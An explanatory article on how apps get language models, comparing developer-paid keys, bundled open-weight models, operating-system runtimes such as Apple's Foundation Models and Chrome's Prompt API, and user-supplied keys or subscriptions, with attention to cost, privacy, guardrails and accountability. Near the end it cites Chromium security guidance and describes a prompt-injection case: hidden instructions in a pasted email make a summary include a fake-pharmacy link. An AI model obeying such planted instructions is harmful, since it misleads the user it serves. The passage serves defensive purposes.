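# AI models supplied by operating systems or paid for with users' own keys: who controls them and who is accountable

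## How does an app get its AI model, and who pays for it?

Apps that summarise documents, answer questions or write code usually rely on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Few app developers build their own model. Most pay to use one from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer opens an account with the provider, pays for the requests the app's users make, and is accountable to the provider for how those users use the model.

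Two alternatives now compete with this arrangement. The model can come with the phone, computer or browser, so the developer buys nothing. Or the user can pay, by letting the app use a model through their own account. Both alternatives change who can see what people do with a model and who can stop them, as well as who pays.

### Models, keys and tokens

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes them as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how the model turns input into a response. Running the finished model on new text is called inference. Every inference uses computing power, so each use of an AI feature costs someone money or at least drains a device's battery.

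Anyone who has a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model themselves. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so everyone else has to send text to servers that run Claude. Apps do this through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests something from another. The request contains the text, the name of the model, a few settings and an API key.

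An API key is a long string of characters that OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes as "a unique code that identifies your requests to the API". The provider matches the key to an account, runs the model and adds the charge to that account's bill. This process doesn't establish who typed the text. Anthropic's *API key best practices* compares a key to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. The owner can also be blamed for someone else's abuse, because the provider first sees whose key was used.

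A login token does a similar job with less exposure. The user signs in on the provider's own site and approves a list of permissions, and the provider then issues the app a token, a string that stands for that approval. The common standard for this exchange is OAuth. Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, points out to its users that under OAuth they never give Kilo their ChatGPT password. (Confusingly, "token" is also the industry's word for the small chunks of text by which providers measure and price the use of a model.)

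Keys and login tokens can also lead to different bills. OpenAI charges for API use separately from a ChatGPT subscription, according to its *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*. A subscriber who pastes an API key into an app therefore pays for that use on top of the monthly plan.

When users supply their own API key, the industry calls it "bring your own key", or BYOK. The term has an older meaning in cloud security. *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses it to mean that a customer generates an encryption key and imports it into a cloud service, which gives the customer more control over access to stored data. An API key identifies the account to charge but doesn't encrypt anything. The provider still receives the user's text in readable form, so BYOK in an AI app's settings is not a privacy feature.

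### Five ways to power one button

A note-taking app might have a button marked "Summarise". A user types up a page of notes after a medical appointment, presses the button and gets three sentences back. The app can get its AI model in five ways, and the button can look the same in all of them.

Even the code can look nearly the same whichever model an app uses. In Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a talk for developers, an Apple engineer switches a program from a model on the phone to one in Apple's cloud, and then to one that the developer ships. Each switch changes a single line of code, and that line determines where the medical notes are processed. The engineer says Anthropic and Google will soon offer Claude and Gemini through the same framework. The talk ends with a reminder that on-device and cloud models differ greatly in privacy and that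 users "deserve to know which they're getting".

#### The developer's own key

Here the developer has an account with a provider and pays for every summary. Anyone who took the app apart could find an account key stored inside it, so a careful developer keeps the key on a server. The notes then go from the phone to the developer's server and on to the provider, and both the developer and the provider can read them.

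The provider and the developer can also refuse requests. The provider's model may decline a request, or a filter may block it. (Such filters and trained refusals are called guardrails.) The developer can add its own filters or cap the number of summaries per day. Either company can also switch the button off. All the app's users share one account with the provider, so if the provider suspends it for one person's misuse, everyone loses the button. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a scrambled code for the individual user. The code lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person and makes it less likely that the whole organisation loses access.

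#### A model shipped inside the app

The developer can instead pack an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights, into the app. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, but that applies to the largest open-weight models, and a phone has room only for small ones. Even a model with three billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and a second app that included its own model of that size would take up another 1.5.

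The model runs on the user's phone, so nobody pays per summary, and the developer has paid only for the labour of building the model into the app. The developer has a licence to use the model instead of an account with a provider. Licences vary, and the OECD notes that permissive ones encourage experimentation but may offer fewer safeguards against misuse. The notes need never leave the phone, although the developer can write the app to send them elsewhere.

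Once the developer has the model file, the model's maker receives no requests, so it cannot block any, and it has no key to revoke. The only remaining safeguards are the refusals the model learned in training and any filters the developer has built in. The developer also has less control than it did with a server. It can remove the button in an update, but the button keeps working, even offline, for users who never install the update. A remote off switch would help only while the phone is online.

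#### A platform runtime

An operating system or browser can hold one model and run it for every app. This service is a platform runtime, and the company that controls it, such as Apple, Google or Microsoft, is the platform owner. A note-taking app, for example, can send notes to the operating system and get a summary back. When Apple opened its on-device model to other companies' apps, 9to5Mac, a news site that covers Apple, reported that developers would pay nothing for the model and that it would work offline with no cloud charges.

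The developer gives up control over which model the app uses and when that model changes. Apple's reference page for the model, *SystemLanguageModel*, lists three versions so far, each tied to particular releases of the operating system: 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4, and 27.0. After a system update, the summaries may read differently even though the developer has changed nothing. Apple also supplies the guardrails, which flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. When a model refuses, the app receives an error, and the developer has to decide what to show the user.

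The developer deals with the platform owner, which in Apple's case also provides the model. When the model runs on the device, the notes stay on the phone. Apple also offers a larger model on its own servers, under the name Private Cloud Compute. For that model to summarize the notes, they have to leave the phone, under Apple's privacy guarantees.

Users can turn the model off here too. In the Apple forum thread *Foundation Models as part of OS*, a developer asked whether apps could count on the model being present. The answer was no, because users can turn off Apple Intelligence (Apple's name for its AI features) in the settings and some older phones cannot run it. The developer replied that local AI features would then have to be "nice-to-haves". That is tolerable for a summarise button, but it is a problem for an app that offers little besides AI features.

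#### The user's key

TanStack's *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)*, a guide for web developers, opens with the motive: "You do not want to pay for provider credits for every user." So the user opens an account with a provider, creates an API key and pastes it into the note-taking app. The provider charges the user its normal rates, and the user agrees to acceptable-use terms with the provider, not the app's developer.

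Even when users pay for the model with their own keys, the app's developer often still handles their requests and may be able to read them. Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key* says that requests from Raycast, an app with built-in AI features, pass through the company's servers even when they use the user's own Anthropic, Google or OpenAI key. There, the company converts them to a common format, arranges fallbacks and does some "final prompt management". Only requests made with a key from OpenRouter, a gateway (an intermediary that forwards requests to many providers), go straight from the app to OpenRouter. TanStack keeps the key in the user's browser and sends it to a relay, which uses it for one call and then discards it. This is a sensible precaution for the key, but the notes also pass through the relay.

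A user who supplies their own key can switch the feature off without anyone's help. Raycast provides a toggle for each key, and the user can also revoke the key at the provider. The provider can cut off that user without affecting other users, whereas suspending a developer's shared account would cut off everyone who relies on it. The developer can still withdraw the feature altogether.

Providers' own advice is in tension with the practice of users giving their keys to apps. Anthropic says entering keys into third-party tools is a common cause of leaks. OpenAI says sharing API keys breaks its terms, but it says this in a passage about colleagues, and the rule may not cover pasting a key into one's own copy of an app.

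#### The user's subscription

Many people already pay a monthly fee for a chatbot. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview that lets eligible subscribers use their ChatGPT plan's allowance in participating apps without an API key, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The user picks the apps and can set a limit for each. A summary made in one of these apps counts against that allowance, and the app's maker may still charge for the app.

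OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* describes two separate permissions. Signing in gives the app the user's name, email address and profile picture. The app needs further approval to draw on the user's ChatGPT allowance. Neither permission gives the app access to the user's ChatGPT conversations or memory. Sharing the allowance is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*.

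The app already has the notes themselves. Kilo sends requests from a connected subscription through its own gateway before they reach OpenAI, unless the user sets up a direct connection on their own machine. When the allowance runs out, the request fails with an error, and Kilo does not move it to a paid route. The user can disconnect the subscription at any time. OpenAI can refuse a request or end a user's access. Because it has limited the preview to participating apps, it also has a say over which apps can join, which it does not have when a user pastes an API key into an app.

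This fifth arrangement is available only if the provider allows it. Anthropic forbids other developers to offer a Claude login in their apps or to route requests through their users' Claude plans, according to the *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code, its programming tool. Developers may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code that users sign into with their own accounts, but this exception doesn't cover a note-taking app. The app's summarise button could run on a ChatGPT subscription if OpenAI admitted the app, but not on a Claude subscription.

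### One button, five sets of answers

The table covers a single press of the button. "Who can read the notes" means who can read them besides the user and the app on the user's own device.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the summary | Who holds the contract | Who can read the notes | Who can refuse the request | Who can switch the button off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own key | Developer | Developer, with the model provider | Developer and model provider | Developer and model provider | Developer or model provider, for all users at once |
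| Model shipped inside the app | Nobody per use; the user's device does the work | Developer, through the licence for the weights | Nobody, unless the app sends them on | Developer, through filters in the app | Developer, if the user updates or the app has a remote switch |
| Platform runtime | Nobody per use on the device; the platform owner supplies the model | Developer, with the platform owner | Nobody if the model is on the device; the notes leave it if the model is in the cloud | Platform owner; developer | User, in the settings; platform owner; developer |
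| User's key | User, per use | User, with the model provider | Model provider; developer too if requests pass through its servers | Model provider; developer | User; model provider, for that user; developer |
| User's subscription | User, through the monthly plan | User, with the model provider | Model provider; developer too if requests pass through its servers | Model provider; developer | User; model provider; developer |

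With the developer's own key, the developer appears in every column. It pays, signed the contract, and can read the requests and end them, so holding it to account for what its users do is at least workable. In the other rows, the developer doesn't have all of those powers. Suppose somebody discovers that a note containing certain instructions makes "Summarise" write fraudulent letters to pensioners. If the app uses the phone's own model, Apple's guardrails might catch the letters, but the developer built the button and will get the complaints. If the fraudster has pasted in a key, the contract is the fraudster's own. The developer's servers may carry the same odd request from hundreds of separate accounts, but the developer has promised the provider nothing about any of them. If the model came inside the app, nobody may even know about the misuse. Each case raises the question of whether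 the party that can act on the misuse is also the party that answers for it.

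## How does an operating system or browser run a model for the apps on it?

When the note-taking app relies on the phone's own model, pressing "Summarise" starts an exchange between the app and the operating system that the user never sees. On Apple devices, the Foundation Models framework handles this exchange. In June 2026, Apple announced a large revision of the framework that lets almost any language model answer an app's request. The revision came with iOS 27. On 14 September, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reported the public release of iOS 27.

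### From the button to the summary

The app names a model and opens a session with it. The session keeps the conversation, and the app passes the notes to the session's "respond" function. In a talk on its cloud models, Apple (2026) says the whole job takes three lines of code.

The session relies on an executor, software written by whoever supplies the model, to run the model. An executor for a local model loads the weights and runs them, while an executor for a cloud model sends the request to a server. The session finds the right executor by its configuration, the settings that come with the model. If the session already has an executor with the same configuration, it reuses that one, so the phone doesn't load the same weights twice. Otherwise it creates a new one. When the app closes the session, the framework releases the executors, which frees the memory or closes the connection.

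The executor then receives the transcript, which is the whole conversation so far. Apple defines six kinds of entry: the developer's instructions, the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, its calls to tools (functions the model can use, such as a database search), the results of those calls, and its responses. In the note-taking app, the instructions might be "Summarise this in three sentences" and the prompt would be the notes. Input formats differ between models, so the executor translates each entry into the format its model uses.

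The developer can also set options, such as how long the answer may be or how much the model should reason first. If the model can't do exactly what the developer asked, the executor can do the nearest thing or return an error. Apple advises approximating where possible and returning an error where no honest approximation exists, for example when the length limit is too short for the form the developer wants filled in.

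The executor sends the answer in pieces. It first sends identifiers for the model and the request, which the developer can use for logging. It then sends the number of tokens in the prompt, so the developer can work out part of the cost before the answer is complete. The text follows, about a token at a time, and the session adds each piece to the transcript as it arrives.

If the user then asks for a shorter summary, the session sends the executor the full transcript again. The executor can compare it with the previous one and process only the new entries. If the app has deleted older entries to save space, the executor has to reprocess everything from the point where the two transcripts differ.

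However, the transcript isn't a complete record of what the model did. A cloud model can search the web partway through an answer, and the supplier's executor may return only the finished text. Apple also describes ways to return citations or search results, but the supplier decides what to pass on.

### Which models can answer

The LanguageModel protocol sets the rules for this exchange. In Swift, Apple's programming language, a protocol lists what a piece of code must provide. To meet this one, a supplier must describe what its model can do and provide an executor. An app can then use the same call to reach models that run in different places.

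The default is Apple's on-device model. The standard version, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters (also called weights) and belongs to Apple's current family of five models, which Apple built "in collaboration with Google". Apps can send the model any number of requests. Its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, was 4,096 tokens in iOS 26.0 and is 8,192 in iOS 27 on newer devices. Either size easily fits a page of medical notes but may not fit a patient's full records.

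Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's servers, gives apps a model that can reason before it answers and has a context window of 32,768 tokens. The developer needs no API key and pays nothing per token. Instead, Apple gives each user a daily limit, tied to their iCloud account, and raises it for subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan. Apple also gives developers a ready-made way to offer a higher limit to users who reach theirs. Some users will therefore pay for AI through a subscription even though the platform owner supplies the model.

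Apple reserves this free access for small developers. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, a developer must belong to the App Store Small Business Program and have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. A developer who stops meeting either condition has six months to move to something else. The developer may then have to pay for every summary, even if the code is easy to change.

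Apple says it never stores the data that users send to Private Cloud Compute. One Apple presenter says that researchers have independently verified the privacy claims, while another, in *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), says only that Apple makes it possible for researchers to verify them. For its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended the service beyond its own servers to Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, and it says the same privacy guarantees apply there.

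Developers can also use an open-weight model to handle the call. Apple supplies two packages for this, Core AI and MLX. MLX can run thousands of models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

The other option is to use an outside cloud model. Anthropic's *Apple Foundation Models* documents a package, still in beta, that makes Claude available through the framework. Requests go straight from the app to Anthropic, and Apple doesn't see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic bills the developer at its standard rates. The developer writes the request in Apple's format, but billing and data handling work as they would if the developer used Anthropic's API directly. The main difference is that some features of that API, such as sending requests in batches, are unavailable because Apple's protocol has no equivalent.

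### Keeping the key out of the app

The provider of a cloud model needs proof that a request comes from a paying customer. Apple tells developers never to store private keys in an app. It also advises companies that write packages for the framework not to accept an API key as plain text, since developers would be tempted to paste one in. Instead, the package should offer a sign-in or fetch a temporary token, and store that token in Keychain, the encrypted storage on Apple devices.

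Apple also recommends device attestation, which lets a server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app. Its service for this is called App Attest. Anthropic's package uses it as follows:

1. The developer registers the app with Anthropic.
2. The first time someone uses Claude in the app on a particular device, the app asks Anthropic for a challenge.
3. Apple's attestation service vouches for the device and the app.
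4. Anthropic checks this and issues a token, which expires after an hour and bills the developer's account.

The developer no longer needs a server to protect the key. But that server also let the developer read requests and block users, and App Attest does neither. Anthropic says the token identifies the app and carries no information about the person using it. Any limit on individual users has to be in the app itself. If the developer revokes the app's registration, every copy loses access to Claude, and the developer has to create a new registration to restore it. Developers who want more control can still send requests through their own server, which Anthropic's package also supports.

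### AICore on Android

Android's equivalent is AICore, a system service that runs Google's Gemini Nano model on the device. Apps use the model through a set of functions called the ML Kit GenAI APIs. Some do a fixed job, such as summarising an article as a bulleted list or correcting spelling. Others let the developer write any prompt or build an agent that calls tools in several steps.

The model available to an app depends on the device. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists three versions of Gemini Nano for custom prompts. The newest, nano-v4, runs on the Pixel 11 series and on Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8 and Fold8 phones. The Galaxy S26 series has nano-v3, and the Xiaomi 15 has nano-v2. Samsung's Galaxy S25 is listed for summaries and proofreading but not for custom prompts. A "Summarise" button could therefore work on that phone while a button with the developer's own prompt,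 such as "List the questions I should ask my doctor", would not.

Google also rations the model more tightly than Apple rations its on-device one. AICore gives each app a quota and returns a "busy" error if the app sends too many requests in a short time. A longer-term quota limits how much battery an app can use. The app must also be the one on the screen, so it can't summarise a backlog of notes while the phone is in the user's pocket. (The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describe an order of July 2026 that will give rival AI services the same background access as Google's own.)

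### Windows and Chrome

Microsoft and Google have built similar services for personal computers. In 2025, Windows offered apps a small Microsoft model called Phi Silica. It ran only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a neural processing unit (a chip designed for AI) that can do at least 40 trillion operations per second. Developers had to ask Microsoft for a token to unlock the model in their apps, and Microsoft updated the model through Windows Update. For other PCs, Microsoft had a separate tool, Foundry Local, that let developers download an open-weight model and run it on an ordinary processor or graphics card.

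Chrome lets web pages and browser extensions use a model through the Prompt API. Their code checks whether a model is available, creates a session and sends it a prompt. If the computer is powerful enough but has no model yet, Chrome downloads Gemini Nano. In 2025 the requirements included 22 gigabytes of free storage, and phones weren't supported. By then all extensions could use the API, but websites could use it only in a trial.

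Microsoft was also testing the Prompt API in its Edge browser that year, with its own model, Phi-4-mini, in place of Gemini Nano. The same website code could therefore get a summary from Google's model in Chrome and from Microsoft's in Edge.

The table sets the four services side by side. The rows for Windows and Chrome describe them as they stood in 2025.

| Service | Model | Hardware | Who may call it | Who updates the model |
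|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Foundation Models framework | Apple's on-device model; a larger one on Private Cloud Compute | Devices that support Apple Intelligence | Any app for the on-device model; small developers' apps for the cloud model | Apple; the on-device model changes with system updates |
| AICore on Android | Gemini Nano, in one of three versions | Phones, tablets and laptops on Google's list | Apps on the screen, within a quota | Google, through AICore |
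| Windows (2025) | Phi Silica | Copilot+ PCs | Apps with a token from Microsoft | Microsoft, through Windows Update |
| Chrome (2025) | Gemini Nano | Desktop and laptop computers with enough storage and processing power | Extensions; websites in a trial | Google, through Chrome |

### How much storage does sharing save?

The usual argument for a platform runtime is that apps can share one copy of a model. For example, if ten apps each contain their own 1.5-gigabyte copy of a model with 3 billion parameters, the copies take up 15 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes if the apps all use the operating system's copy.

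Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* that Apple's AI features need up to 14 gigabytes on newer iPhones with iOS 27, up from 8. That is nearly as much as the ten separate copies in the sum, though the two figures are not fully comparable, because the 14 gigabytes support far more than summaries in other companies' apps. Siri's voices and dictation, for instance, use a second on-device model with 20 billion parameters, which alone would take up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

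Still, the saving depends on how many apps use the shared model. Someone with only one AI app would use less storage if that app brought its own small model and the phone had no shared one. But if they want Apple's AI features anyway, letting other apps use the same model takes up little or no extra storage. Apple warns that its AI features may temporarily exceed their stated storage requirements while the phone downloads new models and removes old ones.

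Apps also can't share a model across runtimes. A Windows PC could hold Phi Silica for its apps and a copy of Gemini Nano for Chrome, and having one would not reduce the storage needed for the other.

### How good are the models?

Apple had its own graders compare answers from its 2026 models with answers from the 2025 versions. The graders looked at whether an answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how well the model presented it. On general text tasks, they preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3 percent, and had no preference on about 31 percent. The improvement was larger in the cloud, where they preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of prompts and the older server model on 8.7 percent.

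These results are good evidence that the models improved, but a developer can't judge from them whether the on-device model is good enough for a particular feature. Apple compared its models, which were still in development, only with its own earlier ones, and it used its own graders. Anthropic, which sells the alternative, describes the on-device model as fast but "sized for lightweight tasks". Apple's more useful advice is that developers should test both of its models on their own feature, and may find that the small one does better than they expected.

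Apple keeps most of the 20-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, in storage and loads only the parts that suit the current request, so between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. A phone normally has to keep all of a model's weights in its working memory, which is much smaller than its storage. The model still needs 12 gigabytes of working memory, which the standard iPhone 17 doesn't have. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026), the model powers Siri's more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. Neither feature generates text for other companies' apps, so a more expensive iPhone may not improve the summaries in a note-taking app.

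### Speed and battery

Figures for speed are harder to find. When Apple introduced its first on-device model in 2024, it reported about 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro. At that rate, a 100-token summary takes a little over three seconds to write. Apple has since replaced both the model and the phone, so current devices are probably faster.

Writing one summary uses little battery. *AgentStop* (2026), a paper on saving energy when AI agents run on consumer devices, cites measurements of Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on an iPhone 14 Pro. Writing 100 tokens, or 60 to 80 English words, used about 3 milliampere-hours, roughly 0.1 percent of the battery. A three-sentence summary is about that long, so fifty summaries would use around 5 percent. Both the model and the phone are old, and the paper cites other work that found local models becoming two to three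 times as efficient each year. An agent that works through a task in many steps writes far more text than a summary button does, so it would use correspondingly more battery.

Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, ran a broader test on a more recent phone, the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. They measured the speed, memory use, energy use and answer quality of eight open-weight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They also compressed each model in two ways, both storing most weights at about 4 bits. The newer method produced smaller models than the standard one but saved almost no additional energy. The model's design mattered more for the battery. One model, which activates only some of its weights for each token, needed as much storage as a 7-billion-parameter model but used about as much energy as one with 1 or 2 billion. That result supports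 Apple's approach with AFM 3 Core Advanced, at least in terms of battery use.

In Ehsani and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-3B offered the best compromise between quality and energy use. It has about 3 billion parameters, the same size as Apple's standard on-device model, but is a different model. They ran their models with llama.cpp, a general-purpose program, and did not test Gemini Nano or any of Apple's models. A platform owner can tune its model for its own chips, so its figures may be better.

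Independent figures are lacking partly because energy use is hard to measure on phones. *EnerInfer* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce that energy use, notes that commercial devices usually can't report their AI chip's power draw separately. Ehsani and colleagues worked around this by estimating energy use from the phone's battery readings. Heat is also a constraint, because the back of a phone should stay below about 42°C to be comfortable to hold.

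Running a model locally also doesn't necessarily save the user's battery. Ehsani and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Nguyen and others, which found that a device usually used less energy fetching text from a server than generating it locally.

### When an update changes the model

Apple's *Foundation Models updates* advises developers to retest their prompts whenever a system update replaces the on-device model. The user who installs the update probably doesn't know that it affects a note-taking app that uses the model.

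A model that is better on average can still be worse for a particular app. In Apple's comparison, graders preferred the older 2025 model's answer on nearly a quarter of prompts. Suppose a developer has spent weeks adjusting the instructions behind an app's "Summarise" feature so that the old model always includes the dose of any medicine. The new model might follow those instructions more closely, or it might leave out the dose because the wording relied on a quirk of the old one. Apple's graders didn't test this app, so we can't tell from their results which will happen.

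The filters change too. Apple adjusted its guardrails in iOS 26.4 to block harmless content less often, and made further changes in iOS 27. A note that used to produce an error may now produce a summary. Developers usually want this, but an app's own safety checks may have relied on the old behaviour.

In *Updating prompts for new model versions*, Apple advises developers to record each prompt's output from the old model, compare it with the new model's, and rewrite the prompt if necessary. Developers have limited time to do this, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program. The app can then check a phone's system version and use the prompt written for it. Developers who keep prompts on a server can correct a bad one, or go back to an earlier one, much faster than those who store prompts in the app and must release an update to change them, but they can't bring back the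 earlier model.

An Android app may have to work with several versions of Gemini Nano, because different phones have different versions. The version on a given phone can apparently change too. An earlier edition of Google's overview listed the Pixel 9 under nano-v2, while the current one lists it under nano-v3. Google's *Gemini Nano* explains that AICore keeps the model up to date, and an app can check which version is on the phone. As on Apple's devices, the developer can adapt the app to the version but can't choose it.

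Developers who want to choose which model their app uses have to give up the shared one. They can use Anthropic's package and specify a Claude model, or include a model in the app, where its weights stay the same until they replace them.

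## Should the platform supply the model, and who should choose which one answers?

An app that uses the operating system's model costs its developer nothing per request, but the developer can't choose the model. Some programmers think this is a good bargain and want operating systems to offer every program a language model, just as they offer a camera or a network connection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects to the way Google has done this in Chrome. The argument is partly about who supplies the model and partly about who chooses it. An operating system could pass requests to a model and still let the app or the user choose which one.

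### The model as a system service

The essay *Embedding Large Language Models as OS-Level APIs* argues that the operating system should supply the model. Developers now add AI in different ways. One sends the user's text to a cloud provider, another packs a small model into the app, and a large company may build its own system. Filters and privacy protections therefore vary from app to app, and users can hardly tell where their text goes. The essay proposes that an app that needs a summary should request it from the operating system, which would check the app's permission, pick a model and run it.

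The essay sets out five principles for such a service. The operating system should use a model on the device whenever it can, and send harder requests to a private cloud that deletes the data afterwards. Users should grant apps access to the model as they now grant access to the camera, and be able to see which apps used it, what those apps sent and whether anything left the device. The service should have built-in filters that companies and watchdogs can inspect. Developers should be able to swap the model behind the service without rewriting their apps. Apple's framework already follows the first two principles and, since June 2026, the last.

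In an *Ask HN* post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, nvader raised the same idea as a practical question. nvader was imagining a small program for browsing data files, in which the user would type a request in plain English and a model would turn it into a search command. nvader asked whether there was a standard way for the program to have the user's operating system do that. Nobody could name one that worked everywhere. One commenter noted that Windows and macOS each come with a small model, so a developer could write code that calls whichever is present. Another suggested a setting called $LLM, modelled on $EDITOR, which Linux programs use to find the user's preferred text editor. nvader most liked a recommendation to use "llm", a command-line tool that passes prompts to any model the user has set up, and thought operating systems might begin to supply such a tool if enough programs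 came to depend on it.

AnyLanguageModel, a code package for Apple's devices, lets developers use nearly the same code for Apple's model, an open-weight model or a cloud model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It copies the format of Apple's Foundation Models framework. According to InfoQ's *AnyLanguageModel*, the package's developer, Mattt, chose this format because Apple's model is available only through that framework, and described the model as "a kind of 'public option'", a fallback built into every Mac and iPhone.

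In American arguments about health insurance, a public option is a government plan that people could buy instead of a private one. Apple's model is similar in that an app can fall back on it when the user has no key or no connection. But the model isn't available on every iPhone. A government also answers to voters for its plan, whereas Apple decides for itself what its model will do and who may use it.

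*The Next Frontier of LLM Applications* (2025), an academic paper, proposes a similar separation for AI apps in general, with separate layers for the app's own logic, the communication protocols, and the hardware that runs the model. Developers could then change one layer without rebuilding the others.

### What does a small developer save?

The claim about cost is true of a model that runs on the device. Suppose a free note-taking app has 50,000 users who each press "Summarise" twice a day. If each summary cost the developer a hundredth of a cent, the bill would be $10 a day, or about $3,650 a year, for an app that earns nothing. The developer would pay nothing to use the operating system's model. Another developer in the Hacker News thread wanted a service for apps whose makers don't want to deal with usage-based pricing, and wrote that the only option at the time was to ask users for a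 key.

The platform owner decides how much developers save. Apple gives free use of its cloud model only to small developers, and Google limits how often an Android app can call Gemini Nano. The essay concedes that an app as large as Instagram or TikTok would overwhelm a service like Private Cloud Compute. A developer whose app depends on free summaries also runs the risk that the platform owner will stop providing them for free.

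A free model is also useless if it can't do the job. One programmer in the thread estimated that a model needs 12 to 14 gigabytes of working memory to give acceptable results, more than most people have to spare. That is a rough guess, and small models keep improving. If the estimate is right, the argument for sharing one model among apps gets stronger, because a Mac with 24 gigabytes can hold one such model and still run other programs, but it can't hold two.

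### Does the text stay on the device?

The essay gives the example of a chat app that summarises private conversations on the phone instead of sending them to a provider's server. This helps a developer who wants to protect users, but it doesn't stop other developers from collecting the data. The note-taking app can still upload the medical notes to its own server for backup or advertising. The log that the essay proposes would record what the app sent to the model, but not what it sent elsewhere.

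The promise also covers only requests that stay local, and under the essay's second principle, harder requests go to a cloud. A careless developer may ignore Apple's reminder to tell users which kind of model they are getting, so users would be better protected if the operating system displayed this itself.

### One place for permissions and safety checks

Apple's arrangement with OpenAI shows how a platform owner can use this position to protect users. Since before iOS 27, Apple has let people send requests to ChatGPT from Siri and from Writing Tools, its feature for drafting and editing text. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* gives the iOS 26 terms. The extension is off until the user turns it on. Apple hides the user's IP address from ChatGPT, although ChatGPT receives the user's approximate location, time zone and device type. If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI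 must not train its models on the request and may store it only if the law requires it to.

Hardly any individual user could have negotiated those terms. But when a user signs in to an OpenAI account, as subscribers must to get the paid features, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply instead. OpenAI may then keep the requests and train on them, depending on the account's settings. The terms also apply only to Apple's own features, so they don't cover a note-taking app that sends text to OpenAI through the developer's account.

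Shared safety filters protect users even when an app's developer never thought about safety. But a filter that serves every app has little information about what each one is for. A question about a fatal dose may be routine in a reference app for nurses and alarming in a children's game. A filter strict enough for the game will block questions that nurses need answered. Apple has already had to loosen its filters because they blocked harmless content.

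Developers also still have to check the model's output, even with a central filter. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, tells programmers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. If the user pastes an email into the medical notes, and the email contains hidden instructions to add a link to a fake pharmacy, the summary may include that link. The guidelines rule out using a model to clean up untrusted data, so the app has to treat even a summary from the operating system's own model as potentially hostile.

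### Mozilla's case against Chrome's Prompt API

Chrome's Prompt API has caused the most public dispute over these ideas. Mozilla at first took a wait-and-see position. It later opposed the API, after talks with Google's developers failed to change their plans, according to *Mozilla frets about Google's push to build AI into Chrome*. CyberInsider reports that Jake Archibald of Mozilla warned of "severe negative consequences" for the web.

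His main argument is that developers adjust their prompts to the quirks of one model. Mozilla's public discussion of the API gives the example of a home announcement system that used Gemini. The model's first announcements sounded too American for the speaker's British voice. When the prompt mentioned the voice, the model produced a caricature of British speech, and the developer had to add instructions to tone it down. Another model might not exaggerate, and the same instructions could make its announcements dull.

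daily.dev, summarising Mozilla's position, compares this to the early 2000s, when websites checked which browser a visitor had and behaved differently for each. Apple's developers may already need a different prompt for each version of its model, but they have only one company's models to deal with. A website would have to allow for Google's model in Chrome and Microsoft's in Edge, and many developers would probably test only in Chrome because more people use it.

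Mozilla's second objection is that Chrome requires users to accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI before they can use the Prompt API, which Mozilla considers a worrying precedent. Browsers don't normally set such conditions. Chrome displays photographs, for example, without requiring anyone to accept Google's rules about them. Cloud models come with rules too, but a developer can choose a provider whose rules suit the website, whereas with the Prompt API the choice of browser determines whose rules apply.

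Mozilla also says Google overstated web developers' support for the API. Mozilla wants more experiments before anything becomes a standard, and has proposed a browser extension with a similar API in which the developer specifies the model. So Mozilla is willing to let websites use language models through the browser, but objects to the browser's maker picking the model.

Mike Wasserman, a Chrome engineer, made most of Google's case. He urged others to keep experimenting and working on the standard despite the criticism, pointed to continuing discussions about compatibility, and asked what people had learned from a year of using the API in browser extensions. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the work, but it leaves open how a website could avoid tuning its prompts to Gemini Nano.

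The proposal got a better defence when the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the main standards body for the web, reviewed it. The minutes, W3C TAG's *Prompt API*, record one participant calling the API "good and needed" for jobs such as sorting data and extracting information from emails, and arguing that it doesn't tie a browser to one model, since a browser could use whichever model the device already has. Another replied that Chrome wasn't going to do that. A third asked what compatibility could mean when a model's answers differ between devices and even between sessions on the same device.

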